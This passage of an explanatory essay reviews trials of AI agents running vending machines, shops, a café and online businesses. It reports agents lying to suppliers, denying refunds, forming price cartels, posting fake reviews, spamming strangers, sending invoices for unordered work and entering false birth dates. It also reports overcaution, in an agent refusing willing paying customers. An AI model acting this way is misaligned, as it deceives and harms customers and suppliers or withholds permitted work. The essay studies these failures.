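| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $626 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $870 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $890 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,251 |

GPT-6 Astra, the leader in September, made more than the $1,000 a month that Mollick had asked for, while Gemini 3 Pro had made less than $500 a month. The research group Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. That figure is a calculation of what is possible and doesn't mean that anyone has done it.

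Getting customers is also much easier in the simulation than it was for Mollick's shop. They come to the machine on their own, in numbers that depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The agent has to stock what they want at a price they will pay, but it never has to make anyone aware of the machine.

### "Do whatever it takes"

The instructions for the simulation tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after one year. Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to the model Mollick used, took this literally. When a customer asked for a refund on an expired Snickers bar, Claude agreed, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". At the end of the year it listed "refund avoidance" among its achievements and said this had saved hundreds of dollars, according to Gay Pages' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a reprint of a Sky News report. The business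 magazine Inc. quotes Andon Labs' finding that the model also lied to suppliers about exclusivity.

In Arena, a second version of Andon Labs' simulation, several agents run machines at the same location. Claude organised a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3. When a rival ran short of Kit Kats, Claude raised its own price for them by 75%. Raising a price during a shortage is harsh but ordinary business, whereas price-fixing by real companies is a crime in the United States.

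Not paying refunds saved the model hundreds of dollars, only a small part of its success, since it finished about $2,500 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Lying to suppliers may have been worth more, because cheaper stock raises the profit on every later sale.

Claude had also worked out that it was in a simulation. A model that believes no real person will be affected has some excuse for cheating, as Andon Labs acknowledges in its post on a later model, so Opus 4.6 might not have treated a real customer the same way. In Mollick's experiment, Claude Code had much milder instructions and still put fake reviews on a page it was building for the real internet.

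The wording of the instructions matters. Li and colleagues gave their agents ethical and legal rules and recorded no violations by Claude Opus 4.7. Andon Labs found the same model deceptive in Vending-Bench, where it was instructed to do whatever it takes. The tasks also differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it supports the view that the fake reviews arose partly because Mollick's instructions didn't mention advertising.

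Newer models have not become steadily more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors, but showed none of their other deception. It also earned less. Deception returned with Fable 5, which told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that did not exist and formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Claude Opus 5 also invented bids from suppliers, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports 11 broken truces with rivals and just $8.54 in refunds.

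Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less, while Opus 5 behaved badly and set a record. Models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't establish that dishonesty increases earnings. Fable 5 was not among the top ten in September either, despite its tactics. A fair test would run the same model through the same year with and without a rule against lying.

### Anthropic's office shop

Real customers caused almost the opposite problem. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom and had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run it under the name Claudius. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius had to generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could take notes, search the web and talk to customers through Anthropic's chat system.

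Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the account of this first phase, describes how customers quickly learned to talk Claudius into staff discounts and free items, ranging from a bag of crisps to a heavy tungsten cube that employees had asked for as a joke. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The shop lost a little over $200 of its starting $1,000 in a month, according to Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*.

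Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, for which the company made many changes at once. It replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius a database of customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering goods.

One of the most useful changes Anthropic made was to have Claudius check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before replying to requests. In the first phase, Claudius had quoted low prices and optimistic delivery dates. With the checks, prices went up and waits got longer, but the answers were more realistic. Anyone who repeated Mollick's experiment could give Claude Code a similar procedure as a skill.

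Anthropic also added a supervising agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive. After its arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the supervisor approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". In one message Cash gave a revenue target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, but put the remaining gap at $12,287.25, about $64 too low.

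Anthropic thinks the business may have made money in spite of its chief executive, Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. A separate agent that designed T-shirts and other branded goods was more successful, partly because it had its own job and left Claudius free to sell food and drink.

By December 2025, Claudius rarely had a losing week, and it had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from better models, because it changed the tools and instructions in the same period. Its staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have helped profits whichever model ran the shop.

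### How much people still did

Claudius never had direct access to a payment system in Anthropic's shop, so a person had to approve each purchase. People also delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and they sometimes had to step in when customers proposed bad deals. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

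Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies, where Andon's staff would order or restock for a fee when an agent asked. The machines had taken in more than $14,000 in total, or about $2,000 each, before subtracting the cost of the goods. At San Francisco wages, paying for a few hours of help a week could easily use up the profit from such a machine.

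Journalists at the Wall Street Journal, a less friendly group of customers, undid the progress when Anthropic let them test the shop in their newsroom. The shop started with a balance of $1,000, and the agent later got permission to place orders of up to $80 by itself. Futurism's *King Claudius* reports that the team ended the trial after three weeks. By then, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, the journalists had persuaded the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

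A prompt shop would be safer in this respect, because customers can't bargain with a checkout page. But if the owner let the agent answer emails, it might well agree to requests for refunds, student discounts or free packs for review.

### The café in Stockholm and the shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 with an AI agent called Mona as manager. People at Andon Labs chose the business and signed the lease, and two human baristas made the coffee. Mona ran on Google's Gemini at first. Its instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself.

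The AI running the café handled the preparations well. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also advertised for staff on LinkedIn and interviewed the applicants. The café took in more than $4,000 in its first 14 days. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes two of its deals, in which a customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

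Mona handled the daily routine much worse. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. It also bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on the eggs and on the 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes Mona bought for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. On some days there was too much bread, and on others Mona ordered it too late for the baristas to make sandwiches.

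Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, saying that Mona lost its memory of a purchase once the order dropped out of it. That explains duplicate orders better than it explains the eggs, since an agent with a perfect memory could still order eggs for a café without a stove.

Over about two months the café paid its suppliers about $15,000 and took in $9,000, so it would have lost money even without wages or rent, and its full loss was larger. In May the Associated Press (2026) reported that less than $5,000 of the budget was left. When a columnist visited in June for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a screen on the wall showed that 18,486 kronor (about $1,700) remained of the original 300,000 (about $28,000). Some of the money went to the costs of opening any café, including a $13,000 lease deposit that the landlord may eventually return.

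Sales also seem to have slowed. If the café took $4,000 in its first two weeks and $9,000 in two months, its average daily sales fell from about $290 in those two weeks to about $110 afterward. The two special deals raised the early figure but explain only part of the drop.

By the time of the columnist's visit, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models ran the café. One barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, found the new manager much more demanding. It counted stock down to the box and requested an explanation when a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. The café had earlier over-ordered, but on the day of the visit most of the menu was unavailable, and there were no cinnamon buns because Mona had not ordered any. The café had lost another 715 kronor before lunch.

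A single visit is a poor basis for comparing two models, especially when GPT-5.5 had inherited a nearly empty bank account. But the café was still doing poorly in November, when Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded sales.

Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, gave its agent somewhat more choice. The agent, Luna, started on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease. It chose the furnishings, the staff and the products, which were gifts and homeware. *On Running a Real Business*, a first-person account in Luna's name, lists a bank account, sales data, email and a phone system among the things Luna controls, and says that Luna asks people for physical work and new tools.

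Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay (Fortune, 2026). In August, Luna dismissed one of them, which made international news. *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* (פוהורילס, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site Ynet, puts the rent at $7,500 a month and the combined losses of the shop and the café at tens of thousands of dollars. Andon Labs can accept such losses because it runs the businesses for research. Luna's budget would cover only 13 months of rent, even with no other expenses.

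### Why the simulation looks so much better

GPT-5.5 turned $500 into about $7,500 in the simulation, then lost money in the café, partly because a real shop costs more to run. The simulated machine's location costs $730 a year, less than a tenth of one month's rent in San Francisco, and it has no staff. A human manager might also have struggled to make a profit from a new café in Stockholm, and there was no human-managed café to compare it with.

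The simulation also leaves out much of the physical world. Goods the agent orders arrive at the storeroom and appear in its inventory automatically. In Stockholm, Mona booked a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, but the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. Mona also accepted a booking for an event with 150 guests without telling the staff.

People are even harder to simulate. The models were ruthless with simulated customers but far too generous with real ones. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to act like a friend who wants to be nice. The office agents were also older models with gentler instructions, so nobody knows whether Opus 4.6 would have refused a colleague a refund in person.

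Mollick's shop would have shared some of the simulation's advantages. It had no rent, no perishable stock and no deliveries that could arrive at a locked door, so most of Mona's mistakes were impossible. Its costs were probably lower than those of any real shop described here. But it had no passers-by, whereas the café could sell coffee to people walking past and Claudius had an office full of curious colleagues.

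### Online shops and charity drives in AI Village

AI Village, the project that one of Mollick's readers had suggested as a test, comes closer to those conditions. In 2025 its agents competed at running online merchandise shops. The winner made $126, about an eighth of Mollick's monthly target. The organisers had told the agents what kind of shop to open, so the result does not show that an agent can find a profitable idea.

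The project has also logged cases of its agents making things up, so an agent's own report of its sales or marketing is weak evidence until somebody checks it against the payments.

Donations are easier to count. AI Village has had its agents raise money for charity twice, and they collected about $2,000 in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, with better models. Two drives are too few to rule out luck, since one generous donor could account for most of the difference. Still, the drop is surprising if the agents' ability was what limited the first drive. It makes more sense if people gave in 2025 partly because an AI asking for donations was new to them. Better models could write better appeals in 2026, but they could not restore that novelty, and they still had to find readers.

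## Agents told to invent a business with real money

Since Mollick's experiment, other people have let agents choose a business and given them real money to run it. One man had tried something similar almost three years before Mollick.

In March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall gave the model a budget of $100 and told it to make as much money as possible without breaking the law. He called the experiment HustleGPT. GPT-4 could only produce text, so Fall carried out its instructions himself. The model chose a website about environmentally friendly gadgets, which would earn a commission when readers bought products through its links. Fall described each step on Twitter. His posts went viral, and the attention led strangers to invest more than $1,000 within days. Fall's updates later gradually stopped without showing a profitable business.

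### A day to grow an app

*We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, by the AI agent testing company Bottleneck Labs, describes a July 2026 trial without a human assistant. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 24 hours to grow a business as much as it could. It had its own Mac, an email address, $350 and unlimited tokens. The business was GutCheck, an iPhone app already in the App Store with 61 users. Because the agent started with a product, it could concentrate on finding customers, which Claude Code never had to do for Mollick.

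The agent began sensibly by taking stock of the cash, users and subscriptions. It made several sound changes to the code, then decided that its time was better spent on attracting users, and it spent most of the day trying to do so. It couldn't post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors kept it from buying advertisements from Apple and Meta. It also asked the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome whether it could promote the app on the group's forum. He agreed, but a bot check stopped the agent, so it asked him to write the post himself, and he did.

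As the deadline approached, the agent turned to worse methods. It sent a great many emails to people who had signed up to try early versions of the app. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. It also ordered a campaign from a testing service, in which 50 people would try the app and have an incentive to pay for it. Any resulting sales would have been the business's own money coming back. Like the fake reviews on Mollick's site, the campaign would have made the product look more popular than it was. GutCheck ended the day with 66 users and no new revenue.

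Bottleneck Labs reports a loss of $447, but the agent's balance fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50. That is exactly the price of the testers, so they were probably its only purchase. The other $347.50 is most likely the cost of running the model, which the company counted as a loss in its next trial. The agent read 320.7 million tokens, so the model would have cost about $1.08 per million, which is believable if OpenAI gave a large discount on text that the agent sent repeatedly. But the next trial cost nearly ten times as much per token, so this explanation isn't certain.

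### Seven agents and 2,797 emails

The next trial, reported in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (5 September 2026), was much closer to Mollick's. The company gave each of seven models $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours. The whole instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The agents had to think of their own businesses, and several chose services an AI could perform by itself. Qwen 3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, sold code audits. Grok 4.5 rewrote job-seekers' CVs, and GPT-5.6 Sol offered to fix a company's web page within 48 hours.

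None of the agents sold anything to a customer. The only income was $5 that Grok paid itself. The agents' combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, a loss of about $51 each. Running the models cost about $2,800 more, or $400 per agent.

The seven agents together attracted only 11 genuine visitors, and their paid advertisements appeared 76 times. Even if each visitor had a 4% chance of buying, there would be almost a two-in-three chance of no sales. So the trial is good evidence that the agents couldn't attract customers, but it provides almost no evidence about whether anyone wanted their services.

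They relied on email instead, and sent 2,797 messages. Grok collected job-seekers' addresses from a public discussion on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. Bottleneck Labs puts the number of addresses at about 780 in one place and 373 in another. One job-seeker complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Qwen sent so many messages that its email services blocked it. It then sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they had never ordered. Grok sent another $81 in invoices. When Bottleneck Labs learned of this, it stopped both agents and cancelled every invoice.

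Qwen had considered whether sending an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but decided that the invoices were legitimate because the recipients had already had a free audit. This shows a weakness in asking an agent to check its own work for dishonesty before it publishes. Qwen checked its plan while it was still trying to make money, and it found an excuse. A second agent with no sales target might have been stricter.

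Almost all the other agents spent most of the trial asleep, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Waiting makes sense when an agent is awaiting replies to its emails, but it is unlikely to bring visitors to a website that has none.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

On 5 December Andon Labs published the largest of these trials, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench. Three current models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours with no human help. Each had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agents could start subagents.

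The agents were not allowed to message anyone who had not contacted them first. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The ban on unsolicited messages ruled out most of what Grok and Qwen had done in the Bottleneck Labs trial. The ban probably prevented few sales, since 2,797 emails had produced none.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
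|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, so an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have done better than all of them. The ranking by profit is also unreliable, because each model ran only five businesses. One business accounted for half of Claude's total loss, and the other four lost about $128 on average. The $53 difference between Claude and Gemini could easily be luck. The difference in sales is harder to attribute to chance, although Astra also advertised very little.

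Andon Labs had earlier found that GPT-6 Astra could make more than $1,000 a month from a simulated vending machine. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra then sold nothing in five real businesses. The two trials differ in many ways, including that the simulation supplies customers automatically, while the agents in MMM-Bench had to find them.

### Caution and false birth dates

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising. It refused to accept websites' terms of service for its businesses, and it asked for human help 21 times, although the trial allowed none. According to Faisal, it also refused people who were ready to pay, because it applied the rule about delivering within 24 hours too strictly. Andon Labs wrote that Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial,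 adds that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data.

Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent of the three models and completed tasks that the others passed to a person. It was also less honest, twice entering made-up dates of birth on sign-up forms and promising customers things it didn't yet have. Claude refused to enter a false date of birth, calling it "a false statement about identity".

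An agent has no date of birth, so it can't truthfully complete a form that asks for one by itself. An owner who wanted a business to run without them might find Neon's approach more convenient, until a bank or an advertising company discovered that the account was based on false information. Neon's shortcuts did not visibly help its businesses, which lost the most money.

Claude's refusal is encouraging, given that an earlier Claude model had put fake reviews on Mollick's site. But a model could easily be strict about a date of birth, which is either true or false, and still be careless about a sales page, where people expect a little exaggeration.

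### The rule that would have excluded Mollick's shop

Mollick's shop could have met most of the rules. A download arrives at once, and the owner can refund a payment without collecting any goods. But the shop would have failed the chatbot rule, because anybody can ask a chatbot for prompts, and Claude Code had produced the whole pack that way.

The rule addresses the objection that customers will stop paying for prompts once they realise they can make their own. It pushed the agents towards products that took the seller more work or that the buyer needed quickly. Claude's two best earners were same-day funeral programmes and the energy reports builders need for a permit. A chatbot could probably help with either, but a family arranging a funeral may well prefer to pay somebody for the finished programme. The funeral programmes averaged $169 per sale and the energy reports $79, compared with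 $39 for Mollick's pack.

This makes MMM-Bench an imperfect test of his idea. The agents couldn't sell the products that are easiest to make, which made their task harder, but they also avoided competing with many free alternatives. A prompt shop would have cost less to supply than a funeral service, but it would still have had to pay to attract visitors, and each buyer would have spent less.

### Sales of $1,300 a month, at a loss

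Claude's businesses took in $697.91 in total, or about $140 each. At that pace, each would take in about $1,300 over a 30-day month, which is 9.35 times as long as the trial. That is above Mollick's $1,000 target, and Claude earned the money without a newsletter or an existing audience.

But $1,300 is revenue, the money customers pay, and Mollick wanted an income. His costs would have been low if he had sold the packs to his own readers, so nearly all of the revenue would have been profit. Claude had to pay to find customers. Adding each business's loss to its revenue gives the amount it spent:

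| Claude's businesses | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $338 | $841 | $503 |
| Rescheck Desk (energy reports) | 4 | $316 | $450 | $134 |
| Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow, combined | 5 | $44 | $325 | $281 |
| Tacky & Bright | 0 | $0 | $95 | $95 |
| All five | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $1,013 |

The average business spent $342 to take in $140. At that pace, its $1,000 would run out after about 16 days. If it had enough money to continue for a month, it would spend $3,200, take in $1,300 and lose $1,900.

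The average is also a misleading guide to revenue, since two of the five businesses took in 94% of the money. The median business took in at most $44, or about $410 a month at that rate. An owner who asked for one business, as Mollick did, would have been more likely to get one of the three weak ones than one of the two that sold well.

Rescheck Desk had the best return, with 70 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent. Two more sales from the same spending would have made it profitable. This is weak evidence for Andon Labs' view that models are getting close to running a profitable business by themselves, since Rescheck Desk was singled out after the results were in and a difference of two sales could easily be chance.

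There are reasons to distrust any monthly revenue or loss figure based on these 77 hours. Four of Claude's 11 sales came from Santa Picked Up, which few people will want in January. Demand for funeral programmes doesn't depend on Christmas, but two sales are too few to establish a monthly rate. On the other hand, some of the spending may have been on one-time purchases, such as a web address, and a longer trial would have let the agents drop advertisements that didn't work. But a new business can also decline, as the café in Stockholm did after its first two weeks.

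The losses also leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. Bottleneck Labs paid about $400 per agent for at most 72 hours. If Claude's businesses cost that much to run, their average loss would rise from $203 to about $600. An agent working at this rate all month would cost about $4,000, four times the income Mollick wanted. These are rough estimates because the models and prices were different. An owner could save most of the money by starting the agent only when an order or complaint arrived. Mollick's shop could have been cheaper still, because a website can sell downloads while the agent is off.

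### Why the agents sold so little

All 12 sales in MMM-Bench came through Google ads. Claude turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people, according to Faisal. The earlier calculation of what Mollick could have paid for a click uses these two rates.

Claude made 11 sales, and 1.7% of clicks led to a sale, which implies about 650 clicks. If it spent all its money on advertising, each click cost about $2.64 and brought in $1.08. At the human conversion rate of 4%, the same clicks would have produced 26 sales and about $1,640, slightly less than the $1,711 Claude spent. Better sales pages would have removed most of the loss, but Claude also needed cheaper clicks or higher prices to make a profit.

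The same clicks, at $2.64 each, would have been far too expensive for Mollick's shop, which priced a pack at $39. To cover the advertising alone, a pack would have had to cost at least $66 at the human conversion rate and $155 at Claude's.

With 11 sales, Claude's true rate could plausibly be from about 0.9% to 3%. That is still below 4%, but the comparison isn't quite fair to Claude, because many businesses run by people have reviews and returning customers, and a three-day-old website has neither. A person who started the same business on the same day might have done no better.

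Astra's results are even less informative. If its clicks also cost $2.64, its advertising bought about 120 of them across all five businesses. At Claude's rate, that many clicks would produce two sales on average, and about one time in eight they would produce none by chance. Astra was right that advertising would lose money for the other two models, but it spent too little to test whether its own products would sell.

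Identity checks were another obstacle, because in July the agent could not prove to various websites that it was a legitimate user. It also had trouble paying for the testers, because its bank's system for issuing cards was broken and its login for a second card had expired. Websites have good reasons for identity checks, including the emails and invoices that Grok and Qwen sent. But the checks affect an honest agent more than a dishonest one, since Claude stopped at a question that Neon answered by making something up.

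An owner could remove many of these obstacles in an hour by opening the advertising and payment accounts in their own name. That would break the rules of MMM-Bench and be slightly more than the single task Mollick was willing to do, though still little work for a business that then ran itself. The trials therefore make agents look somewhat less useful than they would be to an owner willing to help at the start.

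The cost of attracting customers is harder to remove in this way, and 77 hours left little time to find cheaper ways to do it. Search engines can take weeks to send visitors to a new website, and satisfied customers need time to recommend it. Advertising is one of the few methods that work within three days, so the short trial pushed the agents towards an expensive way of selling. A month-long trial would give the free methods a chance, but it would also give the agents more time to spend money on advertisements.

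Neither company gave a group of people the same money, tools and deadline. Many human founders would also have lost money by the end of the third day, and some would have spent more than $203. The results are good evidence that these agents could not make a quick profit on their own, but not that a person would have done better.
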